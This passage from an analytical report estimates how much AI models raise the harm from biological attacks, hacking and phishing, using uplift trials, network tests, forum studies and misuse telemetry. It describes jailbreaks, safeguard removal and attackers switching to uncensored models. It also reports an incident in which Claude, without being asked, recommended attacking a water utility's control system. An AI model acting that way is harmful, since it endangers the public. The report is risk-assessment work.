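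This is still only the uplift in a set of laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, the equipment and a stock of materials, and the participants did not have to join the tasks together into one continuous procedure. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, work in secret, avoid detection and then use the product to hurt people. Let r be the chance that all of these other steps succeed. If the model has no effect on them, the added chance of success per attempt is

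s × r × d

With invented values of 50% for s and 5% for r, the middle estimate of 2.1 percentage points becomes about 5 extra successes per 10,000 attempts, and the high estimate becomes about 22. Both results depend heavily on r, which no uplift trial has measured. A model could also change r. Expert testers said Mythos 5 gave strong support with procurement and with keeping a project secret, although the non-expert teams found it least helpful with acquisition and production.

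Trials don't measure intent either. Their participants are paid volunteers, so the number of people who would seriously attempt an attack has to come from other evidence, including what developers find on their own platforms. A determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow. Other attackers would give up sooner than a participant earning an hourly wage. Righetti says it is not yet known whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

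The laboratory result is more likely to be too low because it describes models from mid-2025, and newer models do considerably better on tests of biology knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that, on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, this 2026 model beat every model the organization had previously tested. Nobody has published a way to convert a higher test score into a higher success rate in a laboratory, so an analyst can only raise the upper end of the range and disclose the adjustment.

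The choice of comparison group has the opposite effect. The control groups in these trials had no AI at all, and Anthropic says it measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. The trials therefore probably overstate what a single jailbreak adds for an attacker who could use an open-weight model instead. Researchers could check this by adding a third group that uses a good open-weight model. According to Righetti, most of the cost of a trial is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

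## Measuring the extra help in hacking and fraud

A chatbot can tell someone how to grow cells, but the person still has to do the laboratory work. Much of hacking and fraud happens on a computer, so a model that can run programs or send emails can do that work itself. The user's skill then matters much less, and a trial that tests only the model's advice can miss most of the help it provides.

The gain may also come from more attempts (a higher A) rather than a higher chance of success per attempt (P1 − P0), as when a scammer uses a chatbot to send five times as many emails. An estimate therefore needs to include the time and money each attempt takes, as well as its chance of success.

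### Novices with a model as adviser

Researchers have published few randomised trials of people attempting hacking tasks with and without a model. The most useful is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which RAND carried out for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated attacks. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

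On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. The estimated gains in completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices' gains were largest on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, part of the effect should be counted in N, because people who would have given up become attackers.

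Most of the biology trials removed some or all of the models' safeguards, but this one seems to have left them on. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The difference between the groups therefore already includes some of the safeguards' effect, and multiplying it by s would count that effect twice.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues compared novices given code written by mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which pooled the results of the eight tasks, estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would outdo a random person without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%. Because that interval includes 50%, which means no difference,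 the result was not statistically significant. The 0.88 measures progress through a task rather than completion, so it can't go into the formula as a change in the chance of success.

Che and colleagues report that weaker performers gained the most, closing an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain could be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

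A hacking contest whose results came out in early 2026 gave the opposite result. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes how 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. The AI teams completed more of them. But IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the gains went to experienced teams and that less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The contest is weak evidence about who gains most, because the organisers didn't assign teams to use AI at random and the teams that chose it may have differed in other ways.

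### When the model does the work

The RAND result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer, using two models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. The prompts to Claude Code contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

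P1 depends on how well the user follows the model's advice, unless the model does the work itself. In that case, P1 is close to the model's own success rate for anyone who can install the software. A novice with a P0 near zero then gains nearly that full rate, while an expert who would have succeeded anyway mostly saves time. So the 18-point gain for novices in the 2025 trial doesn't reliably indicate what they could do with a current model.

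P1 should also be set below 100% for real attacks, because the challenges were puzzles with a known solution and no one was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the speed and cost figures may make the models look faster and cheaper than they are. They recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

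### The AI Security Institute's network test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a considerably harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones. Its designers did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main figures:

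| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are a sample of only one company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks (38%) in a different set involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

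The test conditions also differ from a real attack, and each difference affects a different part of an estimate.

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which amounts to setting s to 1. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% isn't s either, because an attack on a network needs the model's cooperation for hours, which gives classifiers and account monitoring many chances to interrupt it. But a universal jailbreak that went unnoticed might last for the whole attack.

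The network had automated security controls, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching and responding, so the test provides no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real team some time to notice. Security teams vary a lot in how much difference they make. The US cyber agency CISA had its own experts attack two critical infrastructure organisations, and The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. The experts still gained far-reaching control at both.

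A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside, so the success rate applies only to attacks that start from such a foothold. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start from outside and from inside separately.

Some conditions made the task harder, and others could have made it either harder or easier. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. It was also probably better protected than many real companies' networks. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

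An analyst can account for the missing steps by multiplying:

P1 = chance of a foothold × chance of avoiding detection for long enough × chance of success given both

The test measured only the last factor, which was close to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker gets a foothold in 5% of the companies they target and that 40% of those companies fail to notice in time. P1 is then 2%, even though the model succeeded in every completed run. With 1,000 targets, the attacker gets a foothold in 50, spends about $8,400 on model usage ($168 per foothold), and compromises 20. That is $420 per compromised network, plus the cost of getting the footholds. At this price, a 2% chance of success is not reassuring, as it would be if each attempt took a skilled team several weeks.

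An attacker who breaks into a network still has to steal something valuable, extort a payment or disrupt the company's work to cause harm. The test also didn't cover any of these.

The test had no human comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift over skilled people. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months the institute took to build and secure the network, which are times for different tasks. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about the baseline. That model came out in July 2026, so a jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra could greatly increase the capabilities of an attacker whose best alternative is a model at that level, at least against well-protected networks. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Older models may already be good enough against weakly protected networks.

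### Experiments with scam emails

The 54% click rate for both AI-written and expert-written emails goes back to a 2024 experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. (Spear phishing means scam emails tailored to the recipient.) They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, by telling them that they would receive targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned the participants to four groups:

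| Emails | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without human help | 54% |
| Written by AI with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the 54% is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 70%. The true rates for the experts and the AI could therefore differ by 25 points in either direction. The gap between the AI emails and the control email is too large to be chance, but writing quality may not be the only reason for it. The AI emails drew on a profile of each recipient that the tool built from public information, whereas everyone in the expert group received the same offer of a research collaboration.

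The subject of a scam email can greatly change its click rate, even without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of scam email experiments, includes one from 2017 in which researchers sent imitation scam emails to 7,225 students. An email threatening their course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions. Treating the whole 42-point gap in the 2024 experiment as uplift would assume that a scammer without AI could not have picked a better subject.

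Heiding and Lermen later recruited 108 older adults from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California for the experiment in which 11% clicked on an AI-written email. They had no control group, so the 11% doesn't measure uplift. Eight of the twelve clicks came from 91 emails written by Meta's model, and none came from the 33 written by OpenAI's. These numbers are too small to rank the models, because zero clicks on 33 emails is consistent with a true click rate of up to about 9%, roughly the rate for Meta's model. One click was on an email by Claude, although Claude was among the models least likely to help in the refusal test.

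The 11% is also much lower than the 54% in the earlier experiment, but this doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool. The older volunteers received general templates rather than emails based on a personal profile, and they knew that they were in a study about emails.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate emails instead of measuring whether they clicked. Participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than a collection of actual scam emails, and more personalised emails tended to seem less suspicious. This supports the idea that personalisation works, but people rating an email look at it more carefully than they would in a busy inbox, and nothing happens if they get it wrong.

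### From clicks to money

None of these experiments measured money lost, and an ethical one could hardly do so. The usual shortcut is to assume that losses rise in proportion to clicks. On that assumption, raising the click rate from 12% to 54% would multiply the number of victims by 4.5.

The extra people who click on a better email may be more cautious than those who would have clicked on a crude one. Suppose, using invented fractions, that half of the 12 people in every hundred who click on the crude email go on to pay, but only a fifth of the 54 who click on the better email do. The crude email then produces 6 victims and the better one about 11, so the number of victims less than doubles while the number of clicks more than quadruples. Victims could also increase by more than clicks do if the model keeps the deception going after the click. Heiding and Lermen warn that models can hold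 convincing conversations with a victim for days or weeks before asking for money, which an experiment that ends at the click can't measure.

For now, click rates are evidence about the first step only. An analyst should separately estimate the share of clicks that lead to a loss for each kind of email.

### More attempts for the same money

The number of victims from a fixed budget is

victims = (budget ÷ cost per message) × chance of success per message

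Suppose, again with invented figures, that a scammer has $1,000 to spend, each message costs 10 cents, and 0.1% of messages lead to a loss. The scammer sends 10,000 messages and has 10 victims. A model then cuts the cost to 1 cent per message without making the messages any more convincing. The same budget now buys 100,000 messages, which leads to 100 victims.

Because the chance of success per message has not changed, the short formula leaves out all 90 extra victims. Even a very large trial comparing the two kinds of message would also show no difference.

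Lower costs can also make new scams worthwhile. In the example, the cost per victim falls from $100 to $10, so a scam that takes $50 from each victim becomes profitable. Using their own cost model, Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for campaigns with large audiences, though the attacker must first recover the cost of building the system.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described a similar pattern in hacking. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI tools were making attackers faster and more persistent and letting them operate at greater scale and lower cost. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In the harm formula, this mostly raises A. The agency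 attributed the low costs partly to cheap, capable open models and to illegal resale of access to commercial models.

The choice of baseline therefore matters for costs too. If an open-weight model can already write a scam message for a fraction of a cent, a jailbroken commercial model can't cut the cost much further, even if it is far cheaper than human labour.

### What limits the volume

A tenfold fall in the cost of writing is not a tenfold fall in the cost of a message. The scammer also pays for addresses, sending accounts and websites. If writing makes up a share w of the cost and a model makes it ten times cheaper, the number of messages that the same budget buys is multiplied by

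1 ÷ (1 − w + w ÷ 10)

The budget buys 5.3 times as many messages when w is 90%, but only 1.8 times as many when w is 50%. For crude mass emails, w is close to zero because one text can go to a million people. The savings are largest for personalised messages, which used to take human work for every recipient.

Email filters are another limit, and bulk sending tends to trigger them. Many email programs blocked the first versions of the control email in the 2024 experiment, and Heiding and colleagues had to tone it down until it got through. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 scam emails without wrongly flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable. Models can also help attackers get past filters by making every email different, so that a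 filter that looks for known scam texts misses more of them. Attackers can also test their messages on the same models that defenders use.

Payment controls come later in the process, so better writing has less effect on them. A bank that blocks suspicious transfers can stop a loss however convincing the email was. Scammers also need accounts to receive the money. If their accounts can handle only 40 payments before banks close them, the number of victims in the example falls from 100 to 40.

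Scammers can also run out of targets. Sending 100,000 messages to a list of 10,000 people means ten messages each, and the tenth is unlikely to work as well as the first. If only 30 people on the list would ever fall for the scam, sending more messages cannot produce more than 30 victims. Other scammers using the same tools will also write to the same people, so multiplying one scammer's gain by the number of scammers would overstate the total.

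Hackers target systems with unfixed flaws, and defenders are using AI to reduce the number of such systems. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC says that current AI hacking tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may not be.

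An analyst can account for these limits by estimating the number of attempts and the chance of success together, since the chance per message will probably fall as the volume rises. In the example, if sending ten times as many messages cut the success rate from 0.1% to 0.04%, there would be 40 victims instead of 100. That is still four times as many as before.

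## Estimating how many people try and how many follow through

The harm formula multiplies its other terms by N, the number of attackers, and A, the number of attempts each makes in a year. Researchers can't measure either number by testing a model, because both depend on what people want and how far they will go to get it. Most public evidence consists of counts of prompts, accounts or forum posts, and estimating the number of attackers from any of these involves a lot of guesswork.

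### Four groups who send similar prompts

A harmful-looking prompt can come from at least four kinds of people:

| Group | What they do | Effect on a harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Curious people | Test what a chatbot will say, often for fun | None directly, but a jailbreak they share can raise s for attackers |
| Researchers | Send harmful requests to test safeguards | None directly, but they can inflate a count of prompts |
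| People with a harmful wish but no plan | Ask about something they would like to do, then do nothing | Not yet part of N, but easier attacks may turn some of them into attackers |
| People who act | Start a real attempt, with or without a chatbot | They make up N, and their attempts determine A |

Each group needs its own count because the groups grow and shrink for different reasons. News of a new jailbreak might double the number of curious people without adding any attackers. Researchers are few, but they send many prompts. For *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreaks, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test set of 107,250 prompts, probably far more harmful-looking requests than any one criminal would send.

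A single prompt is also weak evidence of intent. In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users, ten of whom are planning a certain attack. All ten ask a particular question about it, and so do 1% of the other users, who are writing a novel, studying the subject or just curious. That makes about 10,000 people who asked. The share planning an attack is a hundred times higher among them than among all users, but it is still only about one in a thousand.

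Counting harmful prompts can also miss attackers whose prompts look harmless. A scammer who wants a fake delivery notice can ask for a polite message about a missed parcel, just as a real delivery company would.

### What chat logs and shared jailbreaks count

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are large public collections of chatbot conversations recorded on free websites. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) used automated moderation tools to pick out the unsafe prompts in both. They then had a language model rate how hard each request would be to carry out, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The average was 1.35 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 for WildChat. It was about one and a half times as high for four widely used sets of harmful test requests.

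People on these sites therefore mostly asked for things that need little effort, while researchers test more requests that need money, equipment or expertise. This comparison is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't give N. The logs don't show what anyone did afterwards, and a person planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a website that records and publishes conversations.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured the complexity of people's jailbreaks in over two million conversations, including some from these two collections. Complexity is relevant to the skill an attacker needs, and therefore to s. It is weak evidence of intent, since a hobbyist may write a more elaborate jailbreak than a criminal.

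The best-known count of people who share jailbreaks is now mainly of historical interest. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts refined and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each over more than 100 days.

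The 803 accounts belong to people who published a jailbreak, so their number is not an estimate of how many attackers there are. Many more people may have copied a jailbreak, and a single Reddit community devoted to jailbreaks had over 13,000 members. But many of the jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts for role-playing games, so some of the people using them may only have wanted an uncensored story.

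The uneven pattern of sharing will probably hold up longer than the counts. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into families with similar wording. Most families were small, and these involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The few large families involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The value of s for people who copy jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on a few successful techniques, and much less on how many people post jailbreaks.

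### How far criminals have taken up language models

Criminal forums are a better place to look for people who act, although many of their users only talk. The largest study so far is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), in which Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of cybercrime forums for threads related to AI. They found 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025, and closely analysed about 3,200. They later extended the search to July 2026.

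Forum users were very interested in "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. Mainstream chatbots were more useful, mostly to people who could already program and used them for ordinary programming. Beginners benefited little from them and still relied on ready-made scripts. People had most clearly adopted chatbots in schemes that earn very little per target and so need huge volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

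In January 2026, forum users began using Claude for programming on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did. They still used it mainly for ordinary code, and many announced finished projects, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Ordinary code usually doesn't require a jailbreak, so a count of jailbreak attempts would miss most of this use.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied 50,761 accounts in nine fraud and hacking communities on the darknet forum Dread, using posts from 2018 to January 2026. AI terms appeared in 0.30% of posts and comments. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but 62% of all mentions were in the hacking community. Together, the bank fraud and money laundering communities had eight mentions in nearly 17,700 posts and comments. These figures probably understate use, because a scammer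 who writes a message with a chatbot has no particular reason to mention it.

The Dread study also gives some idea of how many people stay involved. Sundriyal and colleagues divided fraud into six stages, from getting technical tools to laundering the money. About 91% of accounts were active in only one or two stages. These accounts typically posted twice and stopped posting within a day. Only 89 accounts were active in all three late stages (forging identities, defrauding banks and laundering money) and in at least one earlier stage.

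Neither 50,761 nor 89 is a good value for N. Many of the short-lived accounts probably belonged to people who lost interest, although some may have changed names or moved to private channels. The figure of 89 leaves out anyone who specialises in one stage and pays others to do the rest, and much of this business works that way.

Hughes and colleagues looked only at forums that anyone can join. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also included some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They analysed 163 conversations among 1,661 contributors on 21 forums from the first seven months of 2025. They found growing curiosity about AI, doubts about whether it worked, and worries that using it would expose the user. Because they selected these conversations from more than 12,000 search results, the study can't show what share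 of criminals use AI.

Dupont and colleagues borrow a theory of how innovations spread, in which people hear about a new tool, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, start using it and then judge whether it was worth it. A forum post about AI can come from someone at any of these stages, but only actual use could affect a harm estimate.

Counts of criminal AI products have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which reports on the same study, says that many of the products only resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak prompt attached. A dozen brands may therefore run on only one or two models.

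### Why accounts of criminal uptake differ

Hughes and colleagues' main advice to industry and governments is "don't panic". Some security companies are much more alarmed. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who used Claude to look for targets. Without being asked, Claude identified the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and recommended attacking it. The attack failed. ThreatDown estimated in July 2026 that organisations had about six months to prepare, according to SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* (2026).

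Experts also disagree about individual cases. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports on JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that used an AI agent. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the security company that uncovered it, said that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, pointed out that the AI might have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attacker hadn't encrypted the data in a way that allowed its recovery. If the address was made up, the attacker would earn nothing, but the victim would still have lost the data.

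These accounts are compatible, because a single case can show what an unskilled person can attempt without showing how many people attempt it. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to emphasise the worst cases. Dupont and colleagues give the example of a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claiming that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, which security professionals quickly debunked.

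Hughes and colleagues infer low uptake from the lack of AI-based tools and guides for sale on the forums. They reason that if AI gave criminals a large advantage, someone would be selling these. That seems convincing for beginners' forums, where people try to sell almost anything. It is weaker for organised groups, which don't need to advertise their methods, and Hughes and colleagues accept that their data don't cover such groups.

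The forum data also end in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which can break into a simulated company network by itself. An analyst could reasonably take the forum studies as evidence that AI had not greatly increased the number of skilled hackers by mid-2026. For later years, the upper estimate of N should be considerably higher.

### Skill and motive in rare, severe attacks

Forums are little help in estimating how many people attempt the worst attacks, such as deliberately releasing a virus, because so few do. For these attacks, N depends on how many people both want to carry one out and have the means to do it.

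Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who should we fear more*, model a biological attack as a sequence of steps that an actor has to pass. An actor's "power" combines intent and resources, and the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

If an actor has the same chance p at each of k independent steps, the chance of passing all of them is p^k. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 weak actors with a 10% chance at each step and ten strong actors with a 90% chance. The expected numbers of successful attacks are then:

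| Steps | By 10,000 weak actors | By 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

Sandberg and Nelson's own model gives the same pattern. *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that a powerful actor would probably be behind any biological attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors can quickly overtake as the number of steps falls. (A later paper by Montague (2023) describes the conclusion almost the other way round, with weak actors as the main danger.)

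Suppose that, in the same example, a jailbreak makes one step certain to succeed for everyone. If the attack has four steps, the weak actors gain 9 expected successes and the strong actors 0.7. If it has six steps, the weak actors gain only 0.09 and the strong actors 0.6. Help for novices therefore adds the most harm when few other obstacles remain.

Steps are rarely equally hard, and in Sandberg and Nelson's model the hardest one limits actors the most. An AI model that explains the easy steps very well may therefore add almost no risk.

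Combining intent and resources into one number hides an important difference, because a chatbot can give knowledge to someone who already wants to cause harm but usually can't make someone want to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 out of 100 million adults want to carry out such an attack, and that one adult in 10,000 has the skills. If the two are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If a model lowers the skill requirement so that one adult in 100 meets it, the expected number rises to 1, although nobody's motives have changed.

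This calculation depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe, which is disputed. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people and groups would be motivated and that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was too difficult. Mauroni writes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* that Cassidy Nelson, who co-created the 2020 model, and Rebecca Hersman think AI companies pay too much attention to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and terrorist groups.

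Historical records can't show how many people want to carry out an attack, because those who lack the means usually leave no trace. The small number of past attacks could mean that few people had the motive, or that many did but couldn't act on it. An analyst should calculate the harm under both assumptions.

### Using cost to judge likelihood

Chen and colleagues want safety tests to take account of whether anyone would carry out a request. Their metric for a single reply is

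Expected Harm = severity × chance that the user carries out the act, given the reply

The likelihood that someone carries out a harmful act is inferred from its cost rather than measured directly. Cost includes the expertise, equipment and time the act requires, and whether it is legal. The higher the cost, the lower the assumed likelihood. A language model rated both severity and cost, and people checked the cost ratings.

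Chen and colleagues found that models more reliably refuse to help with threats that cost more to carry out. For one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the attack success rate on medium-severity requests was 34.4% at the lowest cost level and 0% at the highest. They think models should do the opposite, because people are more likely to carry out low-cost threats and, judging by the chat logs, ask for help with them more often.

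The metric improves on an ordinary success rate, which treats all successes alike. But difficulty only covers whether people are able to do something, and likelihood also depends on motive and reward. Chen and colleagues' chart places a random stabbing among the acts that are easy and severe. Almost any adult could commit one, but almost nobody does because very few people want to. Ransomware takes far more effort, yet criminals keep using it because it makes money.

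The metric also leaves out the baseline, which is what someone could do without a chatbot. Someone planning a stabbing gains practically nothing from one, even if the score is high. A model has more room to help with acts that are harder to carry out, so it may be sensible for models to refuse those requests more strictly. The pattern Chen and colleagues found therefore doesn't by itself show that models refuse the wrong things.

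Costs also fall as models improve, as GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap network attacks showed. A cost rating therefore needs a date, as a jailbreak's severity rating does, and should reflect what the attacker could do with the model's help. Cost is probably most useful for comparing acts with similar motives and rewards, such as two kinds of fraud.

### Whether refused attackers switch or give up

A refusal reduces harm only if it changes what the attacker does next. None of these studies followed individual people after a refusal, and a developer that bans a user usually can't see whether that person has moved to another service.

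The closest evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Discussion moved towards open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the downloaded copy. These models were demanding to run, slower and much less capable. Other users bought resold accounts or asked for ways around bans. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder, especially for beginners, but can't deter motivated attackers.

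There are plenty of models to switch to. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Twenty-five of them had more than a million downloads each, yet three criminal forums had only 32 listings related to such models. Most of the downloads probably have nothing to do with crime, since the most popular model, with over 19 million, is a general-purpose one that its developer released without moderation. Lin and colleagues also found experienced forum users teaching newcomers to build their own criminal chatbots, which makes switching easier.

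Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attackers would each have a 10% chance of success if they could jailbreak a model, but the model refuses all of them. Sixty switch to a weaker model and have a 4% chance each, thirty return to their old methods and have a 2% chance each, and ten give up. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 10 to 3, so the refusals prevent seven. If all 100 switched to another model that gave them the same 10% chance, the refusals would prevent none.

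The forum users' low opinion of open-weight models may not last. As these models improve, the 4% in the example moves closer to 10%.

Curious people probably give up more easily than criminals who expect to make money. If harmful prompts on one service fall by half after a new safeguard, the harm may fall by much less, because the people who left were mostly harmless.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for services that get around safeguards, such as making fake nude images of real people. A rising price would be a sign that the images had become harder to make, while a low, stable price would be a sign that the sellers had easily found another model.

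## Using developers' records of misuse

People on criminal forums can exaggerate or hide how they use AI, but a company that runs a model can see what they ask it to do. Misuse telemetry is what a developer learns about misuse from its own logs, classifiers and account investigations. It ought to be the best evidence about N, the number of attackers, and A, how often each one tries. But developers mostly publish case studies and counts of banned accounts. Estimating N or A from these requires knowing how the company found the accounts and how many it missed.

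### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) follows one biological case from the first warning until after the ban. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier seemed to have blocked every exchange about the project.

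The investigators connected the request to an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero data retention service, which doesn't store customers' prompts and replies for later review. Requests that Claude would refuse went to another company's model. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and alerted other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days.

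Each step in a case like this produces a different kind of number:

| Step | What the company can count | Why the count isn't N |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags or blocks a message | Messages | One person can send thousands, and many flagged messages are harmless |
| A reviewer confirms a violation | Violations | Some break a rule without any risk of harm |
| Investigators link related accounts | Operations | They include only what the company noticed and could connect |
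| The company bans the accounts | Accounts | One person can have many accounts, and many people can share one |
| The company publishes a case | Case studies | The company chooses which ones to publish |

The number of banned accounts can be far above or far below the number of people behind them. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

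A count of blocked messages doesn't show how many attempts to get help succeeded, because each blocked message is an attempt that failed, at least for the moment. The count may even fall when attackers get better at avoiding the classifier.

### What a usable rate needs

A published count becomes a usable rate only with four other pieces of information:

- a denominator, such as the number of active accounts
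- a time window
- a definition of misuse
- an estimate of how much misuse the company missed

Without the total number of accounts, nobody can tell whether 1,000 bans is a lot. The definition of misuse also matters, because companies ban people for many reasons, including using a service from a country where it isn't offered. An estimate of harm from fraud needs a count of the accounts used for fraud, and the count for all violations could be many times larger.

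The fourth item usually has the largest effect on the result. Let B be the number of accounts a company bans in a year, v the share of those that were really misusing the model, and d the share of all misusing accounts that the company caught. Then

misusing accounts = B × v ÷ d

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company bans 1,000 accounts and 90% of the bans are correct (v), so it has caught 900 misusing accounts. If those are 30% of all misusing accounts (d), there were 3,000 in total, and if they are 10%, there were 9,000. The company can estimate v by rechecking a sample of its bans, but d also depends on accounts it never noticed.

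One way to estimate d is to review a random sample of accounts that no classifier has flagged. This works poorly when misuse is rare. If reviewers check 10,000 accounts and find no misuse, the true share could still be as high as about 0.03%. On a service with 100 million accounts, the company could have missed as many as 30,000 people or groups, assuming one account each.

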